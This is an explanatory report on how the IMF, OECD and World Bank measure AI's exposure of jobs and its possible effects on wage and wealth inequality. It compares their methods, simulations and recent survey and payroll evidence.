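# IMF, OECD and World Bank assessments of AI's effects on jobs and inequality

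## How the three institutions measure which jobs AI may affect

Three international organisations have published estimates of how many jobs artificial intelligence (AI) may change. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world's economies and lends to governments in financial trouble. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gathers statistics and advises its member countries, most of them rich, on policy. The World Bank finances development in poorer countries. Their best-known figures are 40% of jobs (IMF), 27% (OECD) and 4.5% (World Bank). Much of the difference comes from what each team of economists chose to count, rather than from disagreement about AI.

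The figures are also less official than the headlines suggest. The 40% comes from *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), a staff discussion note, which is a format IMF employees use to publish work for debate. According to its disclaimer, the views are the authors' own and not those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. The 4.5% appears in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which Bank staff write and which carries a similar disclaimer. The 27% comes from the *OECD Employment Outlook 2023*, an annual report on labour markets.

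### Occupations as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks and ask which of them a machine can do. Green (2023) gives the example of a warehouse in *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, a chapter of the *Employment Outlook*. A picker reads an order, walks to the right shelves and takes down the items, which a packer then boxes and labels. If the firm installs an AI system that brings the shelves to the picker, it automates the walking and will probably need fewer pickers. Economists call this the displacement effect.

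Other effects can increase demand for workers. Someone has to monitor and maintain the moving shelves, so the system creates new tasks (the reinstatement effect). If lower costs let the firm cut its prices and sell more, it may hire extra packers and forklift drivers (the productivity effect). AI may also make workers faster at everything they already do. Theory cannot predict whether total employment will rise or fall, because that depends on the relative size of these effects.

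The three institutions use the cautious word "exposure" to mean how far AI's abilities overlap with what an occupation requires. A highly exposed worker might lose the job, or might keep it and get more done.

### How the IMF economists reached 40%

Cazzaniga and colleagues started from an index of AI exposure that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021. Felten and his co-authors scored how far each of 10 AI applications, such as image recognition, overlaps with each of 52 human abilities. Green describes an earlier version of the index, for which 200 online gig workers per application judged whether it could be used for a given ability (image recognition for near vision, for example). The share who thought it could went into the score.

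The index links abilities to occupations using O*NET, a US Labor Department database of almost 1,000 occupations. O*NET rates how important each ability is in each occupation and what level of it the work requires, and the index uses these ratings as weights. An occupation scores high if it depends heavily on abilities where AI is strong. The scores only rank occupations, so a score of 0.8 means that an occupation ranks above one with 0.7, not that AI can do 80% of the work. The scores also do not show whether AI will help workers or replace them.

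The IMF economists added a second index, which Carlo Pizzinelli, a co-author of the note, had built with others in 2023. It measures "complementarity", or how likely AI is to assist people in an exposed occupation rather than replace them. Pizzinelli's team used two other parts of O*NET, which cover the skill level an occupation requires and the physical and social context of the work, including how critical the worker's decisions are and how serious an error would be. The team reasoned that where mistakes would have very serious consequences, society may insist that a human decide, however good the software is. These are case-by-case judgements about what people will tolerate, and Cazzaniga and colleagues expect them to change. For example, patients in a low-income country with few trained doctors may find AI medical consultations quite attractive.

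One can fold the two scores into one:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − θmin))

θ is the occupation's complementarity score and θmin is the score of the least protected occupation. In an invented example, an occupation with an exposure of 0.8 and a θ 0.3 above the minimum has an adjusted exposure of 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Professionals and managers drop a long way on this scale, and clerical occupations are the most vulnerable group.

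For their headline shares, however, the economists kept the scores apart and cut each at its median, the value with half the occupations above it and half below. This gives three groups:

- high exposure and high complementarity, such as surgeons, lawyers and judges;
- high exposure and low complementarity, such as telemarketers and clerical workers;
- low exposure, such as dishwashers and performers, whom the authors do not divide further because AI has little to do in their work either way.

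They then used employment data from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, to find how many people work in each group. The note's main text gives the coverage as 142 countries, but its annex lists 125 for the group averages.

About 40% of workers worldwide are in high-exposure occupations. The share is 60% in advanced economies (27% in high-complementarity occupations and 33% in low-complementarity ones), 40% in emerging markets (16% and 24%) and 26% in low-income countries (8% and 18%). Most of the difference comes from the mix of occupations. Britain has many managers, professionals and clerks, and almost 70% of its employment is highly exposed. The figure is 26% in India, where most workers are craftspeople, farmers or labourers.

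### What the median split does to the figure

The cutoff for high exposure is the median, so about half of all occupations count as highly exposed. The 40% figure is the share of the world's workers in occupations with above-median exposure. It is below half because so many people do manual work.

The share would still be 40% if AI were twice as capable at everything, or half as capable, because all the scores would move with the median and the same occupations would lie above it. The share changes only when occupations change places in the ranking or workers move between occupations, so it is a poor measure of how powerful AI is. The comparison between countries, 60% against 26%, is more informative because it reflects a real difference in the kind of work people do.

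The same reservation applies to Cazzaniga and colleagues' statement that about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies "may be negatively affected by AI". These are the jobs below the median on complementarity, and a cut at the median will tend to put about half of them there. The authors acknowledge that both measures have only a relative interpretation. They also hold the tasks in each occupation and the size of each sector fixed, so they regard the results as more relevant to the short and medium term.

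These measures are not forecasts of job losses. A lawyer, for example, counts towards the 40% but may well earn more because of AI. High complementarity does not fully protect workers, who can still lose out if they lack the skills to use AI or if their employer does not invest in it. The paper also uses these ideas to simulate inequality, which requires many further assumptions.

### How the OECD reached 27%

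In the OECD's chapter, Green uses the same exposure measure, the index of Felten, Raj and Seamans. By that measure, AI had made the most progress in abilities such as ordering information, memorisation and perceptual speed, and the least in those that involve physical strength. Business professionals, managers, chief executives, scientists and engineers are the most exposed, while bricklayers, dancers and farm workers are the least exposed.

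The 27% figure comes from a different exercise and covers largely different people. OECD economists Julie Lassébie and Glenda Quintini asked AI experts how easily current technology could take over each of about 100 skills and abilities. They then used O*NET to find the occupations that rely most on the skills and abilities the experts considered highly automatable. Occupations at the highest risk on this measure account for about 27% of employment in OECD countries on average.

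The occupations at highest risk of automation are mostly low- and middle-skilled, with construction, farming, fishing and forestry near the top. One reason is that Lassébie and Quintini asked about automation technologies in general, including robots and other machinery as well as AI, so manual skills that a chatbot cannot perform may still be automatable. The other is that the skills the experts thought hardest to automate, such as complex problem-solving, high-level management and dealing with people, are concentrated in highly paid work. A manager can therefore be among the workers most exposed to AI and also among those least at risk of automation.

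High risk here means that automation is technically possible. Green points out that firms replace people only where the technology is both feasible and cheaper, so a robot bricklayer would have to cost less than a bricklayer's wage. The exposure index is also dated because it predates the advances in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), and Green warns that both the range of exposed occupations and the extent of their exposure might grow quickly.

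### How the World Bank reached 4.5%

The World Bank's economists looked only at generative AI and used an index that the ILO had developed with NASK, a Polish research institute. Unlike the Felten index, which is based on abilities, this index is based on tasks. The ILO's researchers scored 3,123 tasks in 436 occupations for how feasible it would be to automate each task with generative AI. They then calculated each occupation's average score and how much the scores varied between its tasks.

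If an occupation's average score is high and nearly all its tasks score high, AI could do most of the job, but if some tasks score high and others low, a person still has to do the low-scoring ones. The index therefore uses both the average and the variation to sort exposed occupations into four grades, from low average exposure with wide variation up to high average exposure with little variation. The World Bank treats high exposure as a sign that AI is more likely to automate the job, and medium exposure as a sign of "augmentation", where AI raises a worker's productivity without replacing the worker.

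In August 2026, the World Bank (2026) announced estimates based on employment data for 137 countries. Generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. AI could make 16.2% of jobs meaningfully more productive in low- and middle-income countries and 18.7% in high-income countries. Poorer countries thus face less than a third of the automation risk but have nearly the same scope for augmentation, and the Bank's optimistic advice to them relies on this difference.

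Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, writes in the report's foreword that less than a tenth of jobs in developing economies are susceptible to automation by AI, compared with more than a third in high-income ones. The first figure fits the 4.5%, but the second is much closer to total exposure in high-income countries (32.9%, counting both automation and augmentation) than to the 14.2%. The foreword most likely compares automation alone in developing economies with total exposure in high-income ones. Total exposure is 20.7% in developing economies and 32.9% in high-income ones, a much smaller gap than Gill's sentence implies.

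Even the World Bank's totals are far below those of the IMF economists. The World Bank attributes this to its threshold for exposure, which takes in only about 25% of occupations, while the IMF note's takes in half. When the Bank's economists moved their threshold to the median, they got shares comparable to those in the IMF note. The two institutions also largely agree on how occupations rank by exposure. The correlation between the ILO's index and a later version of the Felten index, adapted to language models, is 0.78.

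Unlike the IMF's measure, the World Bank's can rise as AI improves. The Bank projects that exposure in low- and middle-income countries will reach 25% of employment in 2035 if 2.5% of the remaining unexposed occupations become exposed each year. If breakthroughs in robotics raise that rate to 10%, exposure would pass 50%, because manual work in farming and manufacturing would then count as exposed.

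All these methods share the weakness of assuming that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere. Much of the information on tasks and abilities comes from American workplaces. Green cites tests in which skill ratings from one country largely held in others. But Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend*, the study behind the Bank's country comparison, used skills surveys and found that workers in developing countries do substantially fewer non-routine analytical tasks, the kind that generative AI is best at, even in occupations that count as highly exposed. They conclude that conventional exposure measures systematically overestimate the effect in those countries. If they are right, the IMF economists' 26% for low-income countries is too high, and perhaps the Bank's 4.5% is as well.

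### A judge, a clerk and a construction worker

The differences are easiest to see if one puts the same three people through each measure.

| | Exposed to AI (IMF note, 40%) | Highest automation risk (OECD, 27%) | At risk from generative AI (World Bank, 4.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Yes, with high complementarity | No | Probably not; AI is likelier to assist |
| Clerical worker | Yes, with low complementarity | Depends on the job | Yes, in the most routine jobs |
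| Construction worker | No | Yes | No |

Judges are highly exposed to AI because it handles text well, but society is unlikely to let unsupervised software make rulings. The IMF therefore includes judges in the 40% of jobs exposed to AI, but as workers whom AI will probably help. The OECD's measure leaves them out because their work depends on skills that experts consider hard to automate. The World Bank's report uses the judiciary as an example of work that AI could speed up.

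Clerks are about as exposed to AI as judges but much less protected from being replaced by it. Both the IMF note and the World Bank's index place clerical work among the occupations that AI is most likely to replace. The OECD's result is less clear-cut because it depends on how much a particular clerical job involves dealing with people and solving problems.

The order is reversed for construction workers. Laying bricks takes strength and movement, where AI has progressed least, so neither the IMF note nor the World Bank classifies the job as exposed. The OECD places it in its highest-risk group because its experts also considered machines that lift and build.

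The three figures measure different things, so the 4.5% can't be read as a cautious version of the 27%, or the 27% as a subset of the 40%. They also cover different countries. The IMF economists' 40% is for the world, the OECD's 27% is for its members, and the World Bank's 4.5% is for low- and middle-income countries. For rich countries alone, the nearest equivalents are 60%, 27% and 14.2%, and only the OECD's 27% includes the construction worker.

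## The IMF's case that AI may widen inequality

IMF economists have also tried to work out who would gain and who would lose from AI, because exposure figures alone are not enough to tell whether it will widen inequality. They separate wage inequality (gaps in what people earn from work) from wealth inequality (gaps in what people own). In their models, AI can narrow wage inequality while widening wealth inequality, and they warn much more strongly about wealth than about wages.

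### Who stands to gain within a country

Cazzaniga and colleagues analysed detailed survey data from the UK, the US, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa. They found that the jobs AI is most likely to replace, those with high exposure and low complementarity, make up a broadly similar share of employment at every income level. Earlier waves of automation, by contrast, mainly threatened middle earners. The jobs AI is most likely to assist are concentrated among high earners. In India, and to a lesser extent in the US, complementarity keeps rising up to the highest incomes, while in the UK it levels off. People at all income levels therefore face some risk of displacement, but the gains are likely to go mostly to those who already earn well.

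Graduates are more exposed than other workers, mainly because many hold high-complementarity jobs. In most of the six countries, women are more exposed than men. Their exposed jobs are split about equally between high and low complementarity, so they face both more risk and more opportunity. India is an exception because many women there work in farming.

### Who has managed to change jobs

The harm from displacement depends partly on whether people can move to other work. Cazzaniga and colleagues studied past job moves in Brazil and the UK, where labour force surveys interview the same households for five quarters in a row. In an average year, 43.7% of graduates in Brazil and 29.8% in the UK changed occupation, compared with 38% and 27% of workers without a degree.

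Graduates and workers without a degree differ more in the jobs they move to. More than a third of graduates who left exposed jobs with low complementarity moved to jobs with higher complementarity. Workers without a degree were less likely to make that move. In both countries, wages tended to rise for people who moved into high-exposure, high-complementarity occupations. In Brazil, people who moved from high-exposure to low-exposure occupations tended to earn less per hour.

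Graduates typically move into high-complementarity jobs in their 20s and 30s and change jobs much less after that. Young graduates are therefore the most adaptable group, but they also depend on entry-level jobs to advance. If a clerical job is the usual way into management and AI takes over the clerical work, new graduates may find it harder to start their careers. Workers aged 55 and over who lost a job were less likely than younger people to be working again a year later.

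This evidence comes from ordinary career moves, most of them unrelated to AI. A clerk who became a manager in those years was not competing with thousands of other clerks who had lost their jobs for the same reason. The past rates may therefore make the adjustment look easier than it would be if AI displaced many people at once.

### A simulation of the British economy

To estimate the effect on inequality, Cazzaniga and colleagues used a model economy that matches incomes and wealth in the UK. They assumed that firms adopt AI to its full potential, and compared the economy before AI with the economy after it has fully adjusted. In the model, AI affects incomes through displacement, productivity and complementarity. The first two work much as they do in the warehouse, while complementarity shifts demand and pay towards the occupations that AI assists.

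Three of the note's authors later published the model in full. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, treat each percentile of the income distribution as a separate sector, in which the wage is

wage = (1 − α) × η × Y ÷ l

Here α is the share of the sector's tasks that machines perform, η is the sector's weight in the economy, Y is total output and l is the amount of labour in the sector. Displacement raises α and complementarity raises η. As an invented example, suppose machines go from doing 30% of a sector's tasks to 40%. If nothing else changes, the wage falls by about 14%. If total output also grows by 10%, the wage falls by only about 6%. If the sector's weight grows by 10% as well, the wage ends up about 4% above its starting level. But the weights of all sectors must add up to one, so when one sector's weight rises, others must fall.

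The economists ran three scenarios and assumed in each that the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls by 5.5 percentage points. They took this figure from the UK, where the automation of routine work, along with trade and weaker unions, reduced the share by that amount between 1980 and 2014.

In the low-complementarity scenario, AI only mildly raises demand for the occupations it assists. Output rises by almost 10%. High earners are more exposed and lose more of their tasks to AI, so their pay falls and wage inequality declines.

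In the high-complementarity scenario, output rises by about as much as before, but AI strongly favours well-paid occupations. The share of workers at the top who lose out drops from almost 15% to less than 5%, and wage inequality rises. Low earners' total income falls by 2%, while top earners' rises by almost 8%.

**High complementarity and high productivity.** The economists add close to 1.5 percentage points a year to the growth of workers' productivity over the first ten years. Output rises by 16%. Total income rises for everyone, by 2% for low earners and up to almost 14% for high earners, and wage inequality increases because the gains at the top are larger.

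Wealth inequality rises in all three scenarios. Firms want more capital to use AI, which pushes up the return on capital and the value of existing assets. High earners hold most of those assets. Even in the first scenario, where pay at the top falls, top earners' total income rises because they earn more from their investments.

### Which part of the warning is robust

The IMF's wage prediction is sensitive to two assumptions. Wage inequality rises or falls depending on how strongly AI assists high earners, which nobody has measured, because the complementarity index only ranks occupations. Whether low earners end up richer or poorer depends on the size of the productivity boost, which the IMF's economists chose from the lower end of estimates based on studies of firms.

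Wealth inequality rises in every scenario of the simulation, but every scenario also includes the same assumed fall in the labour share. If AI moves 5.5% of national income from workers to the owners of capital, and rich people own most of the capital, the wealth gap will widen almost automatically unless governments redistribute. The simulation leaves out any change in taxes, benefits or property rights. The result is best read as a prediction that wealth inequality will rise if AI shifts income to capital.

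Even total income does not always become more unequal. In an annex, Cazzaniga and colleagues removed complementarity entirely but kept high earners the most exposed. In that scenario, people at the bottom gained the most, because investment income at the top did not make up for lost pay. The case is extreme, but it shows that the note's concern about income inequality depends heavily on high earners benefiting from AI at work.

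### What the full paper found

Rockall and colleagues used a survey of the finances of 28,588 British workers from 2016 to 2020. They counted an occupation as exposed if it was among the highest-scoring occupations that together account for 30% of hours worked. By that standard, about 60% of workers at the 90th income percentile are exposed to AI, compared with 15% at the 10th. By contrast, nearly half of the lowest earners were exposed to older, routine automation, but fewer than a fifth of the highest earners were.

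The paper measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 100, where one person has everything. The table shows how the coefficient changes in the main versions of the model.

| | Wage Gini (points) | Wealth Gini (points) | Capital share (points) | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 | +6.89 | +5.5 | +9.6% | +0.2% |
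| AI, displacement only | −1.73 | +7.18 | +5.5 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI with complementarity | −0.22 | +7.16 | +5.5 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI with complementarity and extra productivity | −0.22 | +7.16 | +5.5 | +12.2% | +1.6% |
| AI, firms choose how much to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | +10.2 | +20.7% | −0.5% |

In the later paper, complementarity shrinks the fall in wage inequality to 0.22 points, close to no change, whereas in the 2024 note it raised wage inequality. The case that AI will widen wage gaps is therefore weaker in the later paper, but the case about wealth is at least as strong. Average wages barely move in most versions even though output grows by a tenth or more, because most of the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

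In the last row, capital's share is no longer assumed to rise by 5.5 points. Instead, firms decide task by task whether AI is cheaper than a worker. Since AI can do the work of highly paid people, the savings are large and firms adopt much more of it. Capital's share then rises by 10.2 points, and the increase in wealth inequality nearly doubles. This version also relies on a borrowed number, an assumed 80% fall in the cost of adopting AI, which is how much the quality-adjusted price of industrial robots fell in the UK between 1980 and 2014.

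In this model, workers lose tasks and pay but keep their jobs, and they cannot switch occupations. The model also leaves out new kinds of work that AI might create. It is therefore of little use for predicting what would happen if AI put large numbers of people out of work, which would probably be hardest on those with no savings.

### The gap between countries

Cazzaniga and colleagues also introduced an AI Preparedness Index, which scores countries' readiness to adopt AI as a simple average of four components: digital infrastructure; skills and labour market policies; innovation and economic integration; and regulation and ethics. Rich countries generally score highest. Low-income countries are weak in all four areas, so they are less able to benefit from AI, even though it threatens fewer of their jobs.

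*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a later IMF working paper, uses the index, which now covers 174 countries, in a model of the world economy. It estimates that the boost to growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. In a scenario where low-income countries and emerging markets other than China have only half as much access to AI chips, data and infrastructure, the boost to the US is more than three times that to low-income countries. Better preparedness narrows the gap but does not close it.

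Much of this gap comes from the economists' assumption that a country's productivity gain is proportional to the product of its preparedness, its exposure and its access to AI. The US scores 0.77 for preparedness and low-income countries average 0.35, so the formula gives a typical low-income country only 45% of the American productivity gain, even with equal exposure and access. The assumption is plausible, but the model does not test it.

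Data on actual AI use offer some independent support for the IMF's case. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, used data from January 2025 to February 2026 and valued the time that AI saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. They found that AI use in developing economies was largely limited to a small group of professionals, and that countries where English is not an official language faced an extra barrier.

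The gap between rich and poorer countries could still develop differently. Cazzaniga and colleagues point out that low-income countries took up mobile phones quickly, and that AI could ease shortages of skilled workers, for example in schools. But if AI replaces call centre workers in emerging markets, companies may move that work back to rich countries.

### What Kristalina Georgieva has said

In January 2024, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, wrote in *AI Will Transform the Global Economy*, a blog post that accompanied the staff note, that AI would affect almost 40% of jobs (Georgieva, 2024). She wrote that it could raise incomes around the world but could also "replace jobs and deepen inequality".

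Two years later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Georgieva compared AI to a tsunami hitting the labour market. In *‘Wake up, AI is for real.’*, Bove (2026) reported Georgieva's concern that AI was eliminating the tasks young people usually do in their first jobs. She said workers whose jobs get no boost from AI could be "squeezed", and she expected the middle class to suffer.

At the same event, Georgieva made a more hopeful argument about low-wage workers. She said that AI already enhances one job in ten and that the people in those jobs earn more. They spend some of the extra money at local restaurants and on other services, which raises demand for low-skilled work and seems to increase total employment slightly. *AI productivity gains are making the rich richer* (Bove, 2026) describes this argument in more detail.

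This mechanism is reasonable, and the IMF staff's model includes something similar, since a richer economy needs more labour of every kind. But in the note's second scenario, low earners' total income falls even though high earners do well. Everyone benefits from the spillover only in the third scenario, which has a large productivity boost. More restaurant jobs would not necessarily reduce inequality either, because they pay low wages and the people whose spending creates them have gained more.

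Georgieva acknowledged the problem with wages at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok in October 2026. She said the net effect on jobs is positive, but "services don't pay a lot". *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (Kurtenbach, 2026) quoted her worry that young people who would once have gone into routine professional jobs were now serving coffee.

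In Bangkok, Georgieva emphasised the split between workers and owners more. She called AI "a slow-moving tsunami", and The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026) reported her warning that it could tilt the economy towards capital and away from labour. That would also threaten public finances, because governments rely heavily on taxing wages and the spending they fund. According to Fore (2026), in *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming*, she called it a myth that AI was already reducing the overall demand for workers and said it was "shifting demand for people now", though this might change.

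She is also still concerned about poorer countries. Shortly before the meetings, she warned that the AI boom could widen global inequality by leaving some nations behind (*AI 'widening economic inequality', IMF boss warns*, The Jakarta Post, 2026).

During the meetings, Georgieva (2026) repeated in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that roughly 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI, citing the January 2024 note. AI has improved enormously since then, but because of the median cutoff, that alone would not have changed the figure. She also writes that AI could raise global growth by about half a percentage point a year. The note has three scenarios, and everyone gains only in the one based on a much larger boost, a 1.5-point rise in British productivity growth.

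### Policy advice

Georgieva recommends that governments maintain traditional safety nets such as unemployment insurance, pay for retraining, and teach people to use AI. She says firms should remain free to hire the workers they need, while displaced workers get support. Poorer countries also need basic digital infrastructure. Advanced economies score three times as high as low-income ones in this area of the Preparedness Index. These measures cost money, and AI may erode the tax base when public debt is already high.

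She advises that taxes should neither excessively favour automation nor impede it. If a firm must pay payroll tax on a clerk but gets a tax break for software, it may replace the clerk even when the software is no better value. A special tax on AI would have the opposite effect, keeping people in work that a machine could do more cheaply.

Retraining and unemployment insurance help people who lose pay or jobs, but they do little about the most consistent result in the IMF staff's models, that owners of capital gain the most. Rockall and colleagues tested a more direct remedy, a 15% tax on capital with the revenue shared equally among all households. In the version of the model where firms choose how much AI to adopt, the tax lowered the wealth Gini by 3.74 points but also cut output by 26.9% and average wages by 11.8%.

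That loss is larger than the whole gain from AI in the same model, partly because the tax falls on all capital, including machinery and buildings unrelated to AI. Such a large effect from a single model calls for caution. The lowest earners still gain overall once they receive their share of the revenue, but the average worker is substantially worse off.

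## The OECD and World Bank views, and what has happened to jobs so far

The IMF's warnings about inequality come largely from models of how economies might adjust to AI. The OECD has relied more on surveys and employment statistics, and has so far found little sign that AI is reducing the number of jobs. The World Bank is the most hopeful of the three about developing countries. Payroll and hiring records, which now allow a partial check of these views, show fewer openings for young people in some occupations exposed to AI, but no general loss of jobs.

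### The OECD's position in 2023

Green subtitled the OECD's 2023 chapter on AI and employment "No signs of slowing labour demand (yet)". Studies comparing countries, or local labour markets within a country, had found no statistically significant fall in employment where exposure to AI was higher. Over the previous decade, high-skilled workers had gained jobs relative to lower-skilled workers despite being more exposed to AI. Green suggested that AI may have created new tasks for people with the right skills.

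The conclusion also drew on surveys that the OECD carried out in early 2022 among more than 5,000 workers and 2,000 employers. The surveys covered only finance and manufacturing, in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the UK and the US. Respondents reported few changes in employment but also worries about job loss, according to the working paper on the results, *The impact of AI on the workplace*.

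Green also gave two possible reasons why job losses might come later. Few firms had adopted AI, and those that had might be waiting for staff to retire or resign instead of laying them off. The surveys took place before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so they could not capture the effects of generative AI.

### What employers and workers reported in 2026

The OECD repeated the surveys in 2026 with more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers, and covered more countries and sectors. It published the employment results on 1 December in a policy brief, *The employment impact of AI*, which finds no widespread displacement of workers by AI. Few firms say that AI played a major role in reducing their staff. The risk of displacement appears larger for early-career workers, low-skilled workers and people who work for large employers.

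The brief gives the number of countries as 14, but the OECD's page on the surveys lists 13. The OECD surveyed only workers in two of these, Belgium and Poland. The list omits Canada and France, which were among the seven countries in the 2022 round, and adds eight others. Differences between the two rounds may therefore partly reflect the change of countries.

Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* ("AI rarely leads to layoffs", 2026), a Russian newspaper report, gives some of the percentages. Among employers that already use AI, 39% had added staff over the past year and 11% had cut staff, compared with 12% of other employers that had made cuts. Firms that use AI were thus no more likely to cut staff than other firms. The 39% is weaker evidence that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may be more willing to invest in it.

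Among firms that did link job cuts to AI, 38% had paused hiring, 28% had laid people off and another 31% had done both, according to Kommersant. About 69% had thus stopped at least some recruitment. Hiring freezes do the most harm to people still looking for their first job, and nearly half of these firms (47%) said early-career staff had suffered more than experienced staff.

Only 8% of workers knew of AI-related job cuts at their own employer, but 16% seriously feared losing their job to AI within a year. This fear was more common among young people and those without secondary education. Among employers using AI, 71% expected it to have no effect on their headcount over the next year.

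Executives gave similar answers in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to reduce employment by 0.7%, on average. The expected fall in employment follows from the other two figures, because a firm needs fewer workers if their productivity grows faster than its output.

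Employees in the same study expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. This is compatible with the fears in the OECD's surveys because the questions differ. One worker in six can fear losing a job even if workers on average expect their firm to add jobs.

### Why the OECD doubts that AI explains youth unemployment

The OECD (2026) reported in July that 670 million people in its member countries had jobs in May 2026 and that the unemployment rate was 4.9%, close to its historic low. Young people have done less well. The OECD's *From resilience to risk* (2026), the first chapter of that year's *Employment Outlook*, shows that the gap between the unemployment rate of graduates aged 23 to 29 and that of the working-age population has been widening since before the pandemic in Australia, Canada, the European Union and the US.

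The economists' main argument against blaming AI is timing. They estimate that firms began to use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, intensively between mid-2023 and early 2024. If LLMs were the main cause of graduates' difficulties, the gap should have started to widen faster around then, but it did not. For young people without a degree, the gap did begin to grow in the US in early 2024. Since then, however, it has been almost flat in Canada and the euro area, and in Australia it started to shrink in mid-2024.

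A second test uses online job advertisements. The OECD divided the number of new advertisements in the fifth of occupations most exposed to language models by the number in the least exposed fifth, and set this ratio at 100 for the end of 2019. A ratio of 90 would mean a 10% fall in advertisements for the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. The ratio did not change abruptly at the end of 2023. It fell during the pandemic, recovered, and fell again when inflation and interest rates rose. American advertisements for junior positions followed much the same pattern.

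The OECD's economists think the state of the economy explains much of this. Many exposed occupations are in information, finance and professional services, where firms quickly cut hiring when borrowing becomes expensive or the outlook is uncertain. Young people suffer first because they are more likely to be looking for work or to have fixed-term contracts. In the US, hiring has fallen to its lowest level in a decade, and technology companies have cut jobs after overhiring during the pandemic. Longer-term causes include the movement of digital work to other countries. Stéphane Carcillo, head of the OECD's jobs and income division, discussed the same evidence in *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026).

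The timing argument is good evidence that AI is not the main cause of a problem that began years earlier. It is much weaker evidence that AI has no effect, because a gradual effect would not produce a visible break. The starting date is also uncertain, because it comes from LinkedIn data on the hiring of people with AI skills, which may not show when ordinary office staff began using chatbots. Unemployment figures also leave out some of the harm, since a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a café counts as employed. The OECD calls its conclusion preliminary and accepts that the averages may hide substantial effects in particular occupations.

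### AI and pay within occupations

The OECD's research on wages is more encouraging than the IMF's simulations, but older. *What impact has AI had on wage inequality?* summarises a study by Alexandre Georgieff of 36 occupations in 19 countries between 2014 and 2018. Pay grew no faster or slower in occupations more exposed to AI, so there was no sign that AI had changed the gap between high- and low-paid occupations.

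Within occupations, however, pay became more equal where exposure was higher. The study measured inequality by dividing the hourly wage near the top of an occupation (at the 90th percentile) by the wage near the bottom (at the 10th). If one occupation was more exposed than another by about the difference between managers and sales workers, growth in its ratio was 1.5 percentage points lower.

One possible reason is that AI systems learn the best workers' methods and pass them on to weaker colleagues. Another is that the weakest performers leave because they can't adapt, which makes pay more similar among those who remain. The data do not show which explanation is right, or even whether AI caused the change. Pay gaps between men and women, and between younger and older workers, did not narrow in the same way.

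These results come from a period before generative AI had spread, when few firms used AI. They identify a way AI could reduce wage inequality, but they cannot show whether today's systems do. They also leave out income from capital, which produces most of the rise in wealth inequality in the IMF staff's models.

### The World Bank's case for developing economies

In the *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank argues that developing economies have more to gain from AI than rich ones and less to fear. It bases the second claim on its estimate that only 4.5% of jobs in developing economies are at risk of automation. The Bank expects the gains to come mainly from small, cheap tools adapted to local needs. For example, where there are few agricultural advisers, a phone service that answers farmers' questions in a local language would mostly provide help they do not get now, and would replace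 few people.

The same report also warns about call centres and entry-level service jobs. These employ a small share of workers in most developing countries, but Gmyrek and colleagues found that the office occupations most at risk make up a disproportionate share of the good, skilled jobs in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Clerical work gave many people in today's rich countries a route into secure employment and helped women enter the workforce. If AI takes over this work early, poorer countries may lose that route before most of their workers can use it.

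Gmyrek and colleagues compare this to premature deindustrialisation, in which a country's factory employment starts to shrink while the country is still poor. An average job loss of 4.5% can therefore understate the harm, because a country is worse off if most of the jobs AI eliminates are among its best than if the same number are spread evenly across the economy.

### Who has the internet access to use AI

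The Bank's optimism also depends on people being able to use the tools. Gmyrek of the ILO, Hernan Winkler of the World Bank and Mariana Viollaz, a World Bank consultant, studied 135 countries by combining the ILO's exposure index with data on workers' internet access. They found a mismatch between the workers AI threatens and those it could help.

Workers whose jobs AI could automate are usually online already, even in low-income countries. Many of them do office work, and an employer that already has computers and an internet connection can introduce AI software fairly easily. Workers whom AI could help are much more likely to lack adequate internet access. A teacher can teach without a good connection, for example, but cannot use an online AI system to prepare lessons. Earlier research by the same team found that nearly half of the jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean that could benefit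 from AI could not do so because workers lacked basic digital technology.

Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that developing countries may experience AI's disruption before its productivity gains. This directly challenges the World Bank's augmentation estimates, which measure how AI could help workers if they had access to it.

Differences in tasks between countries may reduce the gains further, especially because workers in poorer countries use computers less, as eTrade for all's *New ILO-World Bank paper highlights uneven global impact* points out. Small, cheap tools that run on basic phones and slow connections would partly meet these objections. The Bank's case is therefore stronger as advice about what to build than as a prediction of what will happen without investment in electricity, internet access and skills.

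### What payroll and hiring records show

Much of the debate about young workers concerns the US study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). It used monthly records from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider, to compare employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI with that of people the same age in less exposed ones. By September 2025, employment in the highly exposed group had fallen by 16% relative to the less exposed group, while employment of experienced workers remained stable.

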